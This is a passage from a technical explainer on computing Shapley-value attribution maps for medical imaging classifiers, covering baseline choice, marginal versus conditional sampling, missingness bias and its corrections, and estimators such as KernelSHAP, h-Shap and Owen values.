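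Gorriz and colleagues describe the forest as a separate, after-the-fact model, and they spend much of their paper warning against reading too much into correlations. But they also hope the SHAP values will show which areas the autoencoder handles differently in each group, which the method can't establish. The method is sound when the model under study takes the table as its input, as many simpler dementia classifiers do. A reader can tell which case applies by checking which model the researchers reran on the altered inputs.

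## What to put in place of a removed region

After choosing the regions, the analyst has to choose a baseline to fill the removed ones. A Shapley value compares a region's actual content with that baseline, so the same tissue can raise the score against one baseline and lower it against another.

### Every value is a comparison

A hypothetical CT classifier's score is 0.01 times the mean intensity of one region, in Hounsfield units (HU). The region's mean is 30 HU, so the score is 0.3.

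| Baseline | Base score | Region's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Air, −1000 HU | −10 | +10.3 |
| Soft tissue, 40 HU | 0.4 | −0.1 |

Both values are correct, and adding either one to its base score gives 0.3. Against air, the region counts as very dense, as would almost any tissue outside the lungs. Against soft tissue, it counts as slightly less dense than normal, which is more useful if the region is a faint dark spot in the liver. If the score depended on every part of the liver in this way, an air baseline would give the spot 10.3 and the healthy liver around it 10.4, and the two would look the same on a colour map.

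Every fixed baseline also gives a Shapley value of zero to any region $i$ that already matches it, however much the classifier depends on that region. Replacing the region leaves the scan unchanged, so $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, and all the marginal contributions in the Shapley formula are zero.

This matters for emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue and leaves air-filled spaces close to −1000 HU. Suppose a classifier scores emphysema by counting the lung regions that look like air, and a patient has one diseased region and three healthy ones. The intact scan scores 1. Replacing all four regions with air gives a base score of 4, so each healthy region gets −1 and the diseased region gets 0. Replacing them with healthy lung at −650 HU gives a base score of 0, so the diseased region gets +1 and the healthy regions get 0. The air baseline therefore produces a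 map with no positive region, even though the classifier correctly counted the diseased one. Real emphysema is rarely at exactly −1000 HU, so the diseased region's value under the air baseline would usually be small instead of zero.

Replacing a region with the average intensity causes the same problem for different tissue. Chen and colleagues point out that a mean baseline biases attributions towards zero in image regions that resemble the mean, and they doubt that any single baseline can represent missing information in an image.

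### What zero means after normalisation

Many programs fill removed regions with zeros by default. In a z-scored MRI scan, zero is the average brightness of the organ, not black. If the brain has a mean raw intensity of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, the black background outside the head becomes −4. A tumour with a raw intensity close to 400 becomes roughly zero, so replacing it with zeros changes the scan very little and the tumour gets little credit.

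Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the meaning of zero can be, using a linear model with a binary gender variable. With a zero baseline, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if male is coded as 1, even though the two models make identical predictions.

CT values also lose their fixed meaning once preprocessing rescales them. If −1000 to 400 HU is mapped onto 0 to 1, zero is air, but 0.5 is −300 HU, which lies between the values for lung and fat. An analyst should convert any fill value back to Hounsfield units before interpreting the attribution map.

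### Constants, noise and blur

A constant baseline takes the least computation, with one run of the classifier per coalition. Anyone can reproduce it, and in CT it can represent a specific material. However, a region that already matches the constant gets no attribution, because replacing it changes nothing. Other regions, once filled, become uniform patches with sharp edges that resemble no tissue.

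Filling the region with random noise avoids a flat patch. Noise matched to the grain of the scan would make a soft-tissue patch look more natural, but unrelated noise adds another strange texture. In tests on photographs, Jain, Salman and colleagues (*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, 2022) found that filling patches with a random colour for each pixel distorted a network's predictions in much the same way as filling them with black.

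Blurring keeps the fill close to the original brightness and avoids hard edges. It suits questions about fine detail, such as whether a classifier depends on the spiky margin of a nodule. But it leaves large structures partly visible. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what was in a photograph after blurring all of it, and a large tumour would remain as a soft blob. If the classifier responds to that blob, blurring the tumour lowers the score less than removing it would, so the tumour gets too little credit.

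### Filling regions from other patients

Instead of one fixed baseline, the analyst can fill the removed regions with the corresponding parts of other patients' scans, run the classifier on each combination and average the scores. This is marginal sampling:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\big[f_c(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a scan drawn from a reference group, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. The result is the average of the Shapley values obtained with each reference scan as the baseline, so a blind spot in one reference scan matters less. The base score is the reference group's average score, which is easy to understand. The choice of group also determines what the map explains. If the group is healthy people of the patient's age, the map explains how the patient's score differs from theirs.

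Computing time rises in proportion to the number of reference scans. Brioso and colleagues needed about an hour for 1,000 coalitions of organs on a whole-body CT, so using 20 reference patients would have taken about 20 hours. The scans also have to line up, and in MRI their intensities have to match, or the borders of each pasted region will stand out.

Even when scans are well aligned, a region taken from one may not match the rest of another. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where sampling the removed variables independently of the rest can combine "never married" with "husband". On a scan, the same procedure can put half of an enlarged heart beside half of a normal one.

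Conditional sampling avoids this by drawing only content that fits what remains visible:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f_c(x_S,\, x'_{N \setminus S})\big]$$

A removed region can be filled with samples from its distribution given the visible part of the scan. If the visible half of the heart is enlarged, the sampled half will usually be enlarged too. But this distribution is unknown, and the analyst can't collect scans that match the visible part exactly because no two patients have identical voxels. The analyst therefore has to train another model to approximate the distribution or the classifier's average score over it.

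### The dispute over marginal and conditional values

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional sampling because marginal sampling runs the model on inputs it never learned to handle, where its output may mean nothing. They tested this on artificial data with 20 variables. In ordinary cases all 20 agreed, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest, so the correct explanation of an outlier was known. They counted an explanation as wrong if those five variables did not get the five largest values. Marginal sampling was wrong in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level, because its mixed inputs often looked like outliers themselves. Conditional sampling had a far lower error rate.

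Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it, and argue that finding out what drives a model's output requires intervening on its input, which leads to unconditional averages. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's theory used the wrong average, but parts of the SHAP software computed the right one because they used unconditional averages as an approximation, and researchers who later tried to improve the approximation made it worse.

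Sundararajan and Najmi, who also defend marginal values according to Chen and colleagues, add the requirement that a variable get zero if the model never uses it. Conditional values break this rule. Chen and colleagues cite a model of mortality risk that did not take body mass index as an input, yet conditional values gave body mass index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. The null-player property still holds, because it concerns the game and not the model. Under conditional sampling, restoring an unused variable changes what the analyst fills in for the others, which changes the score.

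The objection is serious for anyone auditing a medical classifier. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if it finds a scanner's mark in the corner of the image and 0 otherwise, and ignores the tumour completely. Half of all scans have the mark, but 90% of scans with a tumour do. A patient has both. The analyst makes the tumour and the corner the two players:

| Regions left intact | Score, marginal | Score, conditional |
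|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tumour | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Corner mark | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of tumour** | **0** | **0.2** |
| **Shapley value of corner mark** | **0.5** | **0.3** |

When the tumour is visible, conditional sampling restores the mark 90% of the time, so the tumour gets two fifths of the credit for a score it did not affect. Marginal sampling correctly identifies what the classifier uses.

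Frye and colleagues see the same behaviour as an advantage. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further to reduce its dependence on the variable for sex. The original and altered networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal value of sex fell to zero in the altered network, but the conditional values were similar for both. A regulator looking for discrimination would want the conditional result, since the altered network could still infer sex from other variables, while a programmer checking which inputs the network uses would want the marginal one.

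For a perfect classifier, the conditional score of a coalition is $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of the disease given the visible regions, so the map depends only on the data. If tumours and swelling always occurred together, two perfect classifiers would get the same conditional map even if one used only the tumour and the other only the swelling.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove a general version of this trade-off in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. Two models that agree on all realistic inputs must have the same conditional values, but their marginal or fixed-baseline values may differ. However, conditional values can be less stable than the others when a small change in the visible region greatly changes what probably surrounds it. This is a plausible risk for medical images because neighbouring parts of a scan closely predict one another.

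*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which uses known causal links between the variables. This requires a causal diagram, which researchers seldom have even for tables of clinical data, let alone for several hundred supervoxels.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for studying how a model works and conditional values for studying which information its predictions depend on. This advice favours marginal sampling or a fixed baseline for checking whether a classifier has learned a shortcut, with some precaution against the strange inputs that both produce.

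### Generative inpainting

An inpainting network fills a gap with plausible content based on what surrounds it, so it is a practical way to approximate conditional sampling. It can produce tissue with natural texture and no visible border. The lung-cancer model audit described later uses a diffusion model to inpaint synthetic healthy tissue in place of nodules.

The network's output depends on its training images. If they include many tumours, it may paint the tumour back in when there is swelling around the gap, and the tumour will then get too little credit. A network trained only on healthy scans would paint healthy tissue. This gives a clear comparison, but the painted tissue no longer follows the conditional distribution for patients. The network may also leave faint artefacts that the classifier can detect, even if the image looks convincing to a radiologist.

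### Missingness bias

A fill can also change a classifier's output simply because the network has never seen anything like it. Jain and colleagues named this missingness bias: a systematic shift in predictions that comes from the act of masking and not from the loss of information. They measure it by comparing how often the model chooses each class before and after random masking:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p' \,\|\, p\big) = \sum_c p'_c \,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

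Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share after masking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is zero if masking leaves the shares unchanged and grows as the two sets of shares become more different. For example, if the model assigns 25% of intact images to each of four classes, and masking raises one class to 47.5% and lowers the other three equally, the divergence is about 0.12.

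The formula doesn't fully match the definition. If 60% of scans show a tumour and a mask covers the whole scan, the best guess is "tumour" every time. An ideal classifier would then score $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ only because the mask removed information, while one that assigned labels at random in the right proportions would score zero. The measure is most informative when the mask covers little of the relevant anatomy.

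This bias carries over into the Shapley values. Suppose a scan has 16 regions, and filling any one of them lowers the tumour logit by 0.25 regardless of what it contained. Every region then gets an extra +0.25, even if it has no diagnostic importance, and together these extras account for 4 points of the logit. The ranking stays the same here, but weak negative evidence would appear positive. Real bias also depends on which regions are masked and how many, so it can change the ranking.

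Jain and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a small vision transformer. As they blacked out square patches, the ResNet's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least noticeable patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the subject. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones, which is one reason to use organs as regions rather than small supervoxels.

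They then made LIME maps with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, maps made with two different colours agreed on the most important patches barely more often than random maps did. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the predictions no faster than removing random patches. KernelSHAP also fits a linear model to the classifier's scores for masked images, so it can fail in the same way. A tumour classifier has no "crossword puzzle" class, but masking can still shift its predictions towards one of the classes it does have.

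### Attention masking and training on masked images

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and converts each one into a list of numbers called a token. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the analyst can drop the tokens from removed regions and run the network on the rest, with no fill. The remaining tokens keep their original positions. If a region's border cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, which removes slightly more than the region.

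In their tests, the transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class, even with large parts of the photograph missing. Its LIME maps didn't depend on a fill colour, because none was used, and they identified important patches much better than random maps. The method doesn't work on convolutional networks. It is also less neutral than it seems, because a transformer trained only on complete scans has not been trained on inputs with half the tokens missing.

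The alternative is to train a network on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random, and its LIME maps then clearly outperformed random maps. But the retrained network is a different network, so its maps may not apply to the one the hospital uses. Developers can avoid this problem by training the clinical model with masking from the start.

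Frye and colleagues keep the original model and train a surrogate model to predict the original's output from a partly masked input. With enough data and flexibility, the surrogate's output approaches the conditional average. On handwritten digits, the surrogate had a squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.026 for a generative model and 0.045 for marginal sampling, and needed about a tenth as many model runs as the generative model. However, a surrogate gives conditional values, so it also credits regions that the original model never uses.

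### Correcting the output on masked scans

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied missingness bias in medical data and proposed a remedy that needs much less computation. Their main example is a vision transformer that classifies brain MRI slices as glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour or no tumour. The model detected the tumour in one intact slice, and still detected it when they masked part of the slice in one pattern. When they blacked out other, irrelevant patches, the model switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across the dataset, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy", even when they avoided masking the central patches where tumours were most likely to be.

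Their method, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its logits. If $z$ is the list of logits for a masked image, the corrected list is

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is a square table of weights and $b$ a list of offsets. With four classes this takes only 20 numbers. To find them, Sridhar and colleagues run the classifier on pairs of intact and masked images and choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on the masked image predicts the class the classifier chose for the intact one. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum in which the search could get stuck, and the training runs they timed took five seconds or less. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate.

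They used the same type of transformer on three image datasets: the brain MRI slices, the CheXpert chest radiographs and the BreakHis microscope images of breast tissue. The table shows the missingness bias averaged over masking rates; lower is better.

| Method | Brain MRI | Chest radiographs | Breast tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill, no correction | 0.118 | 0.170 | 0.187 |
| Mean-colour fill | 0.151 | 0.097 | 0.420 |
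| Attention masking | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.154 |
| Retraining on masked images | 0.0007 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
| MCal | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

Filling with the mean colour helped on radiographs but made things worse on the other two datasets. Attention masking helped only slightly on two datasets and increased the bias on brain MRI. Jain and colleagues got much better results with it on photographs. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number, made almost no difference, as expected, because it can't change which class ranks first.

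Sridhar and colleagues also tested a language model on two sets of medical exam questions and decision trees on three tables of clinical data. MCal had the lowest bias on seven of the eight datasets. On the other, brain MRI, retraining had the lowest bias by a factor of about eleven. On two of the tables, the decision trees' own handling of missing values at least doubled the bias.

The comparison with retraining is uneven because MCal used a separate correction for each masking rate, while a single retrained model was used for all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal usually does worse than retraining when it uses one correction for all rates, and that more intensive retraining sometimes beats MCal even with separate corrections.

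The evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker than the evidence that it reduces bias. The test on brain MRI kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and measured how much confidence the classifier lost. The classifier corrected with MCal lost less confidence. But a classifier that reacts less to masking will do better on this test with any ranking, even a random one, so the result doesn't establish that the rankings improved.

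The SHAP and LIME experiments also used a single correction for all masking rates, and this limits what can change in a Shapley map. By linearity, if the analyst explains the corrected logit of class $c$, region $i$ gets

$$\phi_i^{\text{corrected}}(c) = \sum_k W_{ck}\,\phi_i(k)$$

The offsets cancel, and the corrected glioma map is a weighted sum of the four original maps. This sum can remove a shared drift towards "healthy", but it can't reveal a region missing from all four. For a yes-or-no classifier with one logit, the correction only multiplies the whole map by a constant. This limit doesn't apply to separate corrections for each masking rate or to maps of probabilities.

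MCal needs the classifier's logits, which some commercial services don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a linear correction may not be enough for other kinds of model. Their image tests used one transformer design and two-dimensional images, so MCal's effect on convolutional networks and whole CT or MRI volumes is unknown.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) studied confidence instead of class frequencies in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*. They found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the masked inputs that explanation methods use, which is another reason to be careful with Shapley values on the probability scale.

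### Neutral and learned baselines

Some researchers choose the baseline according to the model. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) look for an input that scores exactly at the classifier's decision threshold. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between the patient's score and the threshold, so they explain the decision more directly. Many inputs meet this condition, so the method narrows them down by using matching percentiles of every variable. Izzo and colleagues tested it only on small networks with at most 23 variables, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules it out for a large image network.

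Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, learn a baseline that removes as many of the model's interactions as possible without creating new ones. They show how the baseline affects Shapley values using the function $f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$ at $x_p = 3$ and $x_q = 4$. Setting $x_p$ to 2 or $x_q$ to 3 makes the function zero, and with those values as baselines, each variable gets a Shapley value of $0.5w$. With 1 as the baseline for both, $x_p$ gets $-w$ and $x_q$ gets 0.

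On small colour photographs, the interactions that remained or newly appeared after masking came to 0.12 of the original total with the learned baseline, compared with 0.40 for conditional sampling, 0.66 for zeros, 0.73 for blur and 0.80 for the mean. This comparison favours the learned baseline because the method searches for a baseline that does well on this measure. The learned baseline also takes a lot of computation, and its content may have no clinical meaning, in which case a radiologist could not say what the map compares the patient with.

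### Choosing a baseline for CT, MRI and radiographs

In CT, the best default is usually the Hounsfield unit (HU) value of healthy tissue from the same organ. For a lung nodule or emphysema, this is aerated lung, at roughly −700 to −600 HU. For a liver lesion, it is the average value of the patient's own healthy liver, which also accounts for any contrast agent. Adding noise that matches the scan avoids unnaturally flat patches. Air is appropriate outside the body, or when the question is what happens if the tissue is absent.

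MRI needs a separate baseline for each contrast, because the same tissue may be dark in one and bright in another. The average intensity of normal-looking tissue from the same patient is a safer baseline than a value from another scanner. Zero is acceptable after z-scoring if the report describes it as the average organ intensity and the lesion is clearly brighter or darker than that. When the players are whole contrasts, replacing one with zeros gives the network a featureless brain of average intensity, so a network trained to handle missing contrasts is better.

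A chest radiograph superimposes ribs, lung and heart, so no single grey level represents healthy tissue at a given point. Inpainting or aligned images from other patients make more sense than a constant fill, and blurring may be enough for small findings.

With any of these fills, the analyst can check for missingness bias before computing a map by masking regions well away from the lesion on a few dozen scans and counting how often the prediction changes. If most of the changes go to one class, the analyst needs to retrain the classifier, apply a correction such as MCal, or use larger regions. It also helps to compute the map with a second plausible baseline and report both base scores. A region that changes sign between the two maps may be real evidence, but the reader needs to know what it was compared with. Readers also need to know which fill a deletion test used, because the results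 depend on it.

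## Estimating the values on a full-size scan

Once the analyst has chosen the score, the regions and the baseline, each region has one exact Shapley value. Computing it takes one run of the classifier for each of the $2^M$ coalitions of $M$ regions. That is manageable for a few organs or MRI contrasts, but the analyst has to estimate the values for a finer map, because 200 regions have about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ coalitions, which would take about $5 \times 10^{49}$ years at a thousand runs per second.

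### Sampling random orders

The most direct estimator uses the same method as the table of orders for the invented chest CT, but with a random sample of orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, the analyst restores the regions one at a time, runs the classifier after each region is restored and credits that region with the change in score. A region's estimate is its average credit across the sampled orders.

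Each order of 200 regions needs 199 new runs, because the intact scan and the fully replaced scan are the same in every order. A hundred orders therefore take about 20,000 runs, or about 20 hours at the 3.6 seconds per coalition that Brioso and colleagues needed for organs on whole-body CT.

Sampling random orders requires no assumptions about the classifier, and its error is purely random. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the standard error. In the invented chest CT, restoring nodule A adds 1 or 2 to the classifier's score with equal probability. The standard deviation is therefore 0.5, and the standard error after 100 orders is 0.05.

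A simple refinement is to follow each order with its reverse. If A comes before B in one, it comes after B in the other, so a single pair of orders gives the exact values for the chest CT, and for any scan whose regions interact only two at a time. Chen and colleagues call this antithetic sampling and cite evidence that it does nearly as well as far more complicated schemes.

Another version estimates each region separately. It needs twice as many runs for the same number of marginal contributions, but it can use more of them on the regions whose contributions vary most. Chen and colleagues compared several estimators on tree-based models of tabular data. With 10 and 79 variables, KernelSHAP with antithetic sampling converged fastest, but with 280 variables the versions that adapted to each variable did better. To find out why, they added 100 irrelevant variables to the smallest dataset,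 and the adaptive versions slowed down the least. A scan cut into hundreds of supervoxels probably resembles this case, since most of them will hardly affect the score.

Sampling has failed if the standard errors are as large as the differences between the regions' values. The analyst can check for this by splitting the sampled orders in half and comparing how the two halves rank the regions.

### KernelSHAP

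KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per region such that the base score, plus the numbers for the intact regions, predicts the score of each coalition as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\varnothing \neq S \neq N} w(S)\Big[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

The weight $w(S)$ would be infinite for the intact scan and for the fully replaced one, so the regression has to fit both exactly, which gives the constraint $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With these weights and this constraint, the $\phi_i$ that best fit all coalitions are the Shapley values.

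In the chest CT, all six partial coalitions have the same weight, and the best fit is 1.5, 1.5 and −1, as before. The fit is off by 0.5 on four of the six scores, because a sum of separate effects can't reproduce the overlap between the nodules. For nodule A alone, for example, it predicts 1.5, but the real score is 2.

In practice, the analyst draws a sample of coalitions with probability proportional to $w(S)$, runs the classifier on each, and solves the regression for that sample. The weights favour coalitions with very few or very many regions intact, so with 200 regions, about half the draws have at most ten intact or at most ten removed. The nearly empty scans help isolate a region's effect, but they resemble the training data least, so missingness bias can affect them badly.

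Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, measured how long KernelSHAP takes to converge on photographs cut into 196 patches. Even when they paired each coalition with its complement, it needed between 300,000 and 1.2 million runs, or 30 minutes to 2 hours per photograph. At 3.6 seconds per run, 300,000 runs would take more than 12 days. Brioso and colleagues used 2,000 coalitions for several hundred supervoxels. That may have been enough, since the number needed depends on how strongly the regions interact and how strict the stopping rule is, but it is so far below Covert, Kim and Lee's figures that it is reasonable to ask for evidence of convergence.

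The clearest sign of failure is too few coalitions for the number of regions. With 200 regions, the regression has 199 free unknowns, so it needs at least 199 distinct coalitions to determine the answer. Some versions penalise large values, which produces an answer even with fewer coalitions. The penalty makes the estimates steadier but biases them, so a stable map may still be wrong.

### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

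Two faster methods use the network's internal computations and compare the scan with a set of reference scans. They can give a value to every voxel without running the classifier on any coalitions.

DeepSHAP builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT. For each reference, it runs the scan and the reference through the network and records how much each unit's activation differs between them. It then works backwards from the difference in output, dividing each unit's difference among its inputs, until it reaches the voxels. The final map is the average over the references. The amount of computation grows with the size of the network and the number of references, but not exponentially with the number of voxels.

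GradientSHAP extends Integrated Gradients to many references. It picks a reference, blends it with the scan in a random proportion, computes the gradient of the score at that blend, and multiplies the gradient by the difference between the scan and the reference. It repeats this with other references and proportions and averages the results.

Both approximate the Shapley values that marginal sampling would give with the same references. The approximation is exact for a linear model but can be inaccurate even for a single unit of a real network. For example, a unit might output $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ is evidence for cancer and $x_2$ is evidence against it. The scan has $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the reference has 0 for both.

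| Method | Value of $x_1$ | Value of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| DeepSHAP, with its simplest rule | 2 | −1 |
| GradientSHAP | 2 | −1 |

If $x_2$ comes first, it has no effect, because the unit can't go below zero. The exact calculation includes this case. GradientSHAP omits it because blending changes both inputs together, and DeepSHAP omits it because it uses only the two endpoints. All three rows sum to 1, so checking the sum doesn't reveal the errors. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

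Memory is another limit. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, ran the SHAP software's versions of both methods on images of 1.2 and 1.9 million pixels. Memory constrained these two methods more than the others in the comparison, and their maps looked blank because the highlighted pixels were too small to see. Even a head CT of 30 slices, each 512 × 512 pixels, has nearly 8 million voxels, at least four times the number of pixels in those images.

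The best way to check the estimates is to compare them with values obtained by sampling random orders on a few scans. Adding up the voxel values within each region allows only a rough comparison, because a region's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its voxels' values.

### Searching quadrant by quadrant

Instead of valuing every region, Teneggi and colleagues search for the few that matter. Their method, h-Shap, works as follows:

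1. Cut the image into four quadrants and treat them as the only players. They have 16 coalitions, so 16 runs give exact Shapley values.
2. Discard every quadrant whose value is zero or below a chosen threshold.
3. Cut each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant replaced.
4. Stop at a minimum size and give all the surviving squares an equal share of the credit.

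If $k$ of the $n$ smallest squares are relevant, the search takes at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ runs. Finding three relevant squares among 1,024 takes at most 240 runs. In a volume, cutting each block into eight would take 256 runs per block. Repeatedly cutting blocks in half takes fewer runs, at four per cut.

h-Shap assumes that a region is positive if any part of it is, so the classifier must output 1 when at least one relevant square is visible and 0 otherwise. A quadrant with a value of zero then contains nothing relevant, and h-Shap can safely discard it. The exact Shapley values of all relevant squares are also equal, which is why h-Shap can give them equal shares.

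Bleeding or a malaria parasite can fit this assumption, but atrophy does not. Atrophy is tissue loss that may be spread over much of the brain, and a classifier may recognise it only by comparing distant areas. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 when at least three of the four quadrants are intact and 0 otherwise. In the first round, each quadrant gets a value of 0.25, so h-Shap keeps all four. In the second round, only one quadrant is visible at a time, so the classifier outputs 0 for every coalition, and h-Shap discards everything and returns an empty map, although the classifier was certain about the full scan.

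Evidence against the class also violates the assumption. If a quadrant contains a nodule and a calcified scar whose effects cancel, its value is zero and the search drops both.

Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks that fit the assumption well: finding a cross among coloured shapes, a malaria parasite at a particular stage in a blood smear, and a green traffic light in a street scene. The classifiers for the crosses and the parasites were over 99% accurate, and the one for traffic lights was about 95% accurate. In all three, h-Shap's maps overlapped best with the target objects, and h-Shap ran 10 to 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods; only Grad-CAM was faster.

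The overlap scores measure localisation in a way that favours h-Shap. Any pixel with a value above one millionth counted as highlighted, so a method that gives tiny values to the whole background scores badly even if its largest values are in the right place. However, h-Shap leaves discarded squares at exactly zero.

In the malaria images, h-Shap failed when its smallest squares were too small. The map stayed intact when they were somewhat smaller than a cell but fragmented at 5 × 5 pixels, because the classifier couldn't recognise a parasite from such a small piece. An analyst can check for this by repeating the search with several minimum sizes.

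### Dropping slices from a head CT

Removed slices don't need to be filled in if the classifier accepts scans of any length. Teneggi, Yi and Sulam (2022) used this property in *Weakly Supervised Learning Significantly Reduces the Number of Labels Required* to explain a classifier that detects bleeding inside the skull. The network encodes each CT slice separately, combines the results in a weighted average and outputs one score for the examination. To remove a slice, they left it out of the input.

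They trained the network on about 17,400 examinations, each with a single label for the whole scan. For comparison, they trained a second network with a label for every slice, which took about 35 times as many labels. The two performed about equally well on held-out examinations from the same dataset, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.960 and 0.961, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On one of two external datasets, the network with fewer labels did significantly better, with an area of 0.954 against 0.924.

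To find the slices with bleeding, h-Shap repeatedly split the stack in half and discarded any half without a positive Shapley value. Discarding these halves is reasonable here because a scan counts as positive if any slice shows bleeding. Removing slices was also fairly realistic because the researchers had trained the network on random subsets of each scan's slices, but those subsets had at least ten slices and the search goes down to one.

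Choosing slices by their Shapley values worked about as well as choosing them by the network's own slice weights or with the network trained with slice labels. Shapley values did slightly better on the smaller external dataset.

Within each chosen slice, the researchers ran h-Shap on quadrants, filling the removed ones with average values from the training scans. A bleed can straddle the border between quadrants, so they shifted the grid in twelve directions and averaged the maps. They compared the results with expert annotations on 1,162 slices from one dataset and 130 from the other. Neither h-Shap nor Grad-CAM was consistently better across types of bleeding. The Shapley calculation therefore helped most in choosing slices and gave no clear gain in locating the bleed within them.

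### Owen values and ShapBPT

Owen values also use a hierarchy, but they don't require the classifier to respond to any single relevant part. Guillermo Owen proposed them in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. To value a player, the calculation considers every combination of players within that player's group, but includes or excludes each other group as a whole.

On an image, the groups form a tree in which each region $T$ splits into two halves, $T_1$ and $T_2$. For a pixel $i$ in $T_1$, the value is the average of two cases, one with $T_2$ intact and one with it replaced:

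$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

Here $Q$ is the part of the image outside $T$ that is currently intact. The recursion starts with the whole image and an empty $Q$. When it reaches a region it won't split further, it measures how much restoring that region changes the score and divides the change equally among the region's pixels.

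Owen values have the same sum as Shapley values but usually differ from them individually. In the earlier example, the classifier scores 6 only if A, B and C are all intact, so each region has a Shapley value of 2. If the tree first separates C from A and B, the Owen values are 1.5 for A, 1.5 for B and 3 for C. Separating a different region first would give that region the value of 3 instead.

The number of runs grows as $4^d$ for a full tree of depth $d$, so the software limits the number of runs and keeps splitting the region with the largest total value. This can miss a region whose positive and negative parts cancel, because its total is small. Strongly negative regions may also stay coarse. If the map changes noticeably when the analyst doubles the limit, it needs more runs.

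The SHAP software's PartitionExplainer cuts each rectangle in half along its longer side, whatever the image shows. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of regions from the image itself. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions that give the lowest combination of colour range, area and perimeter. The top of the tree tends to separate whole objects from the background, so the method can reach an object's outline in fewer splits.

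Seven experiments tested ShapBPT on photographs, covering object recognition, object detection, facial features and defects in hazelnuts. ShapBPT generally did better than PartitionExplainer on tests of overlap with the target and on tests that removed or restored pixels in order of importance. Even when limited to 100 runs, it beat most of the other methods.

In one experiment, the "classifier" was a formula that measured what share of the target object was visible. The correct map is therefore known, so overlap with the object is a fair test of accuracy. But the formula has no interactions between pixels, so any tree split down to single pixels would give exact Shapley values. The experiment shows that the image-based tree finds outlines sooner, but it can't show how well Owen values handle interactions.

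Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 people to rank four maps by how well each helped them understand the model's prediction. Each person ranked the maps for four photographs.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| PartitionExplainer | 6% | 3.24 |

People clearly preferred ShapBPT, but the study didn't test whether its maps helped them predict what the model would do. A map with crisp outlines may look more convincing, so the preference is evidence of plausibility.

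None of the experiments used medical scans. The approach should work better for a bright bleed on CT than for a tumour nearly as bright as the surrounding tissue, because the tree may merge parts of the tumour with healthy tissue before joining them to each other. Image noise could also cause errors, since a single very bright or dark voxel widens a region's intensity range.

### Learned explainers

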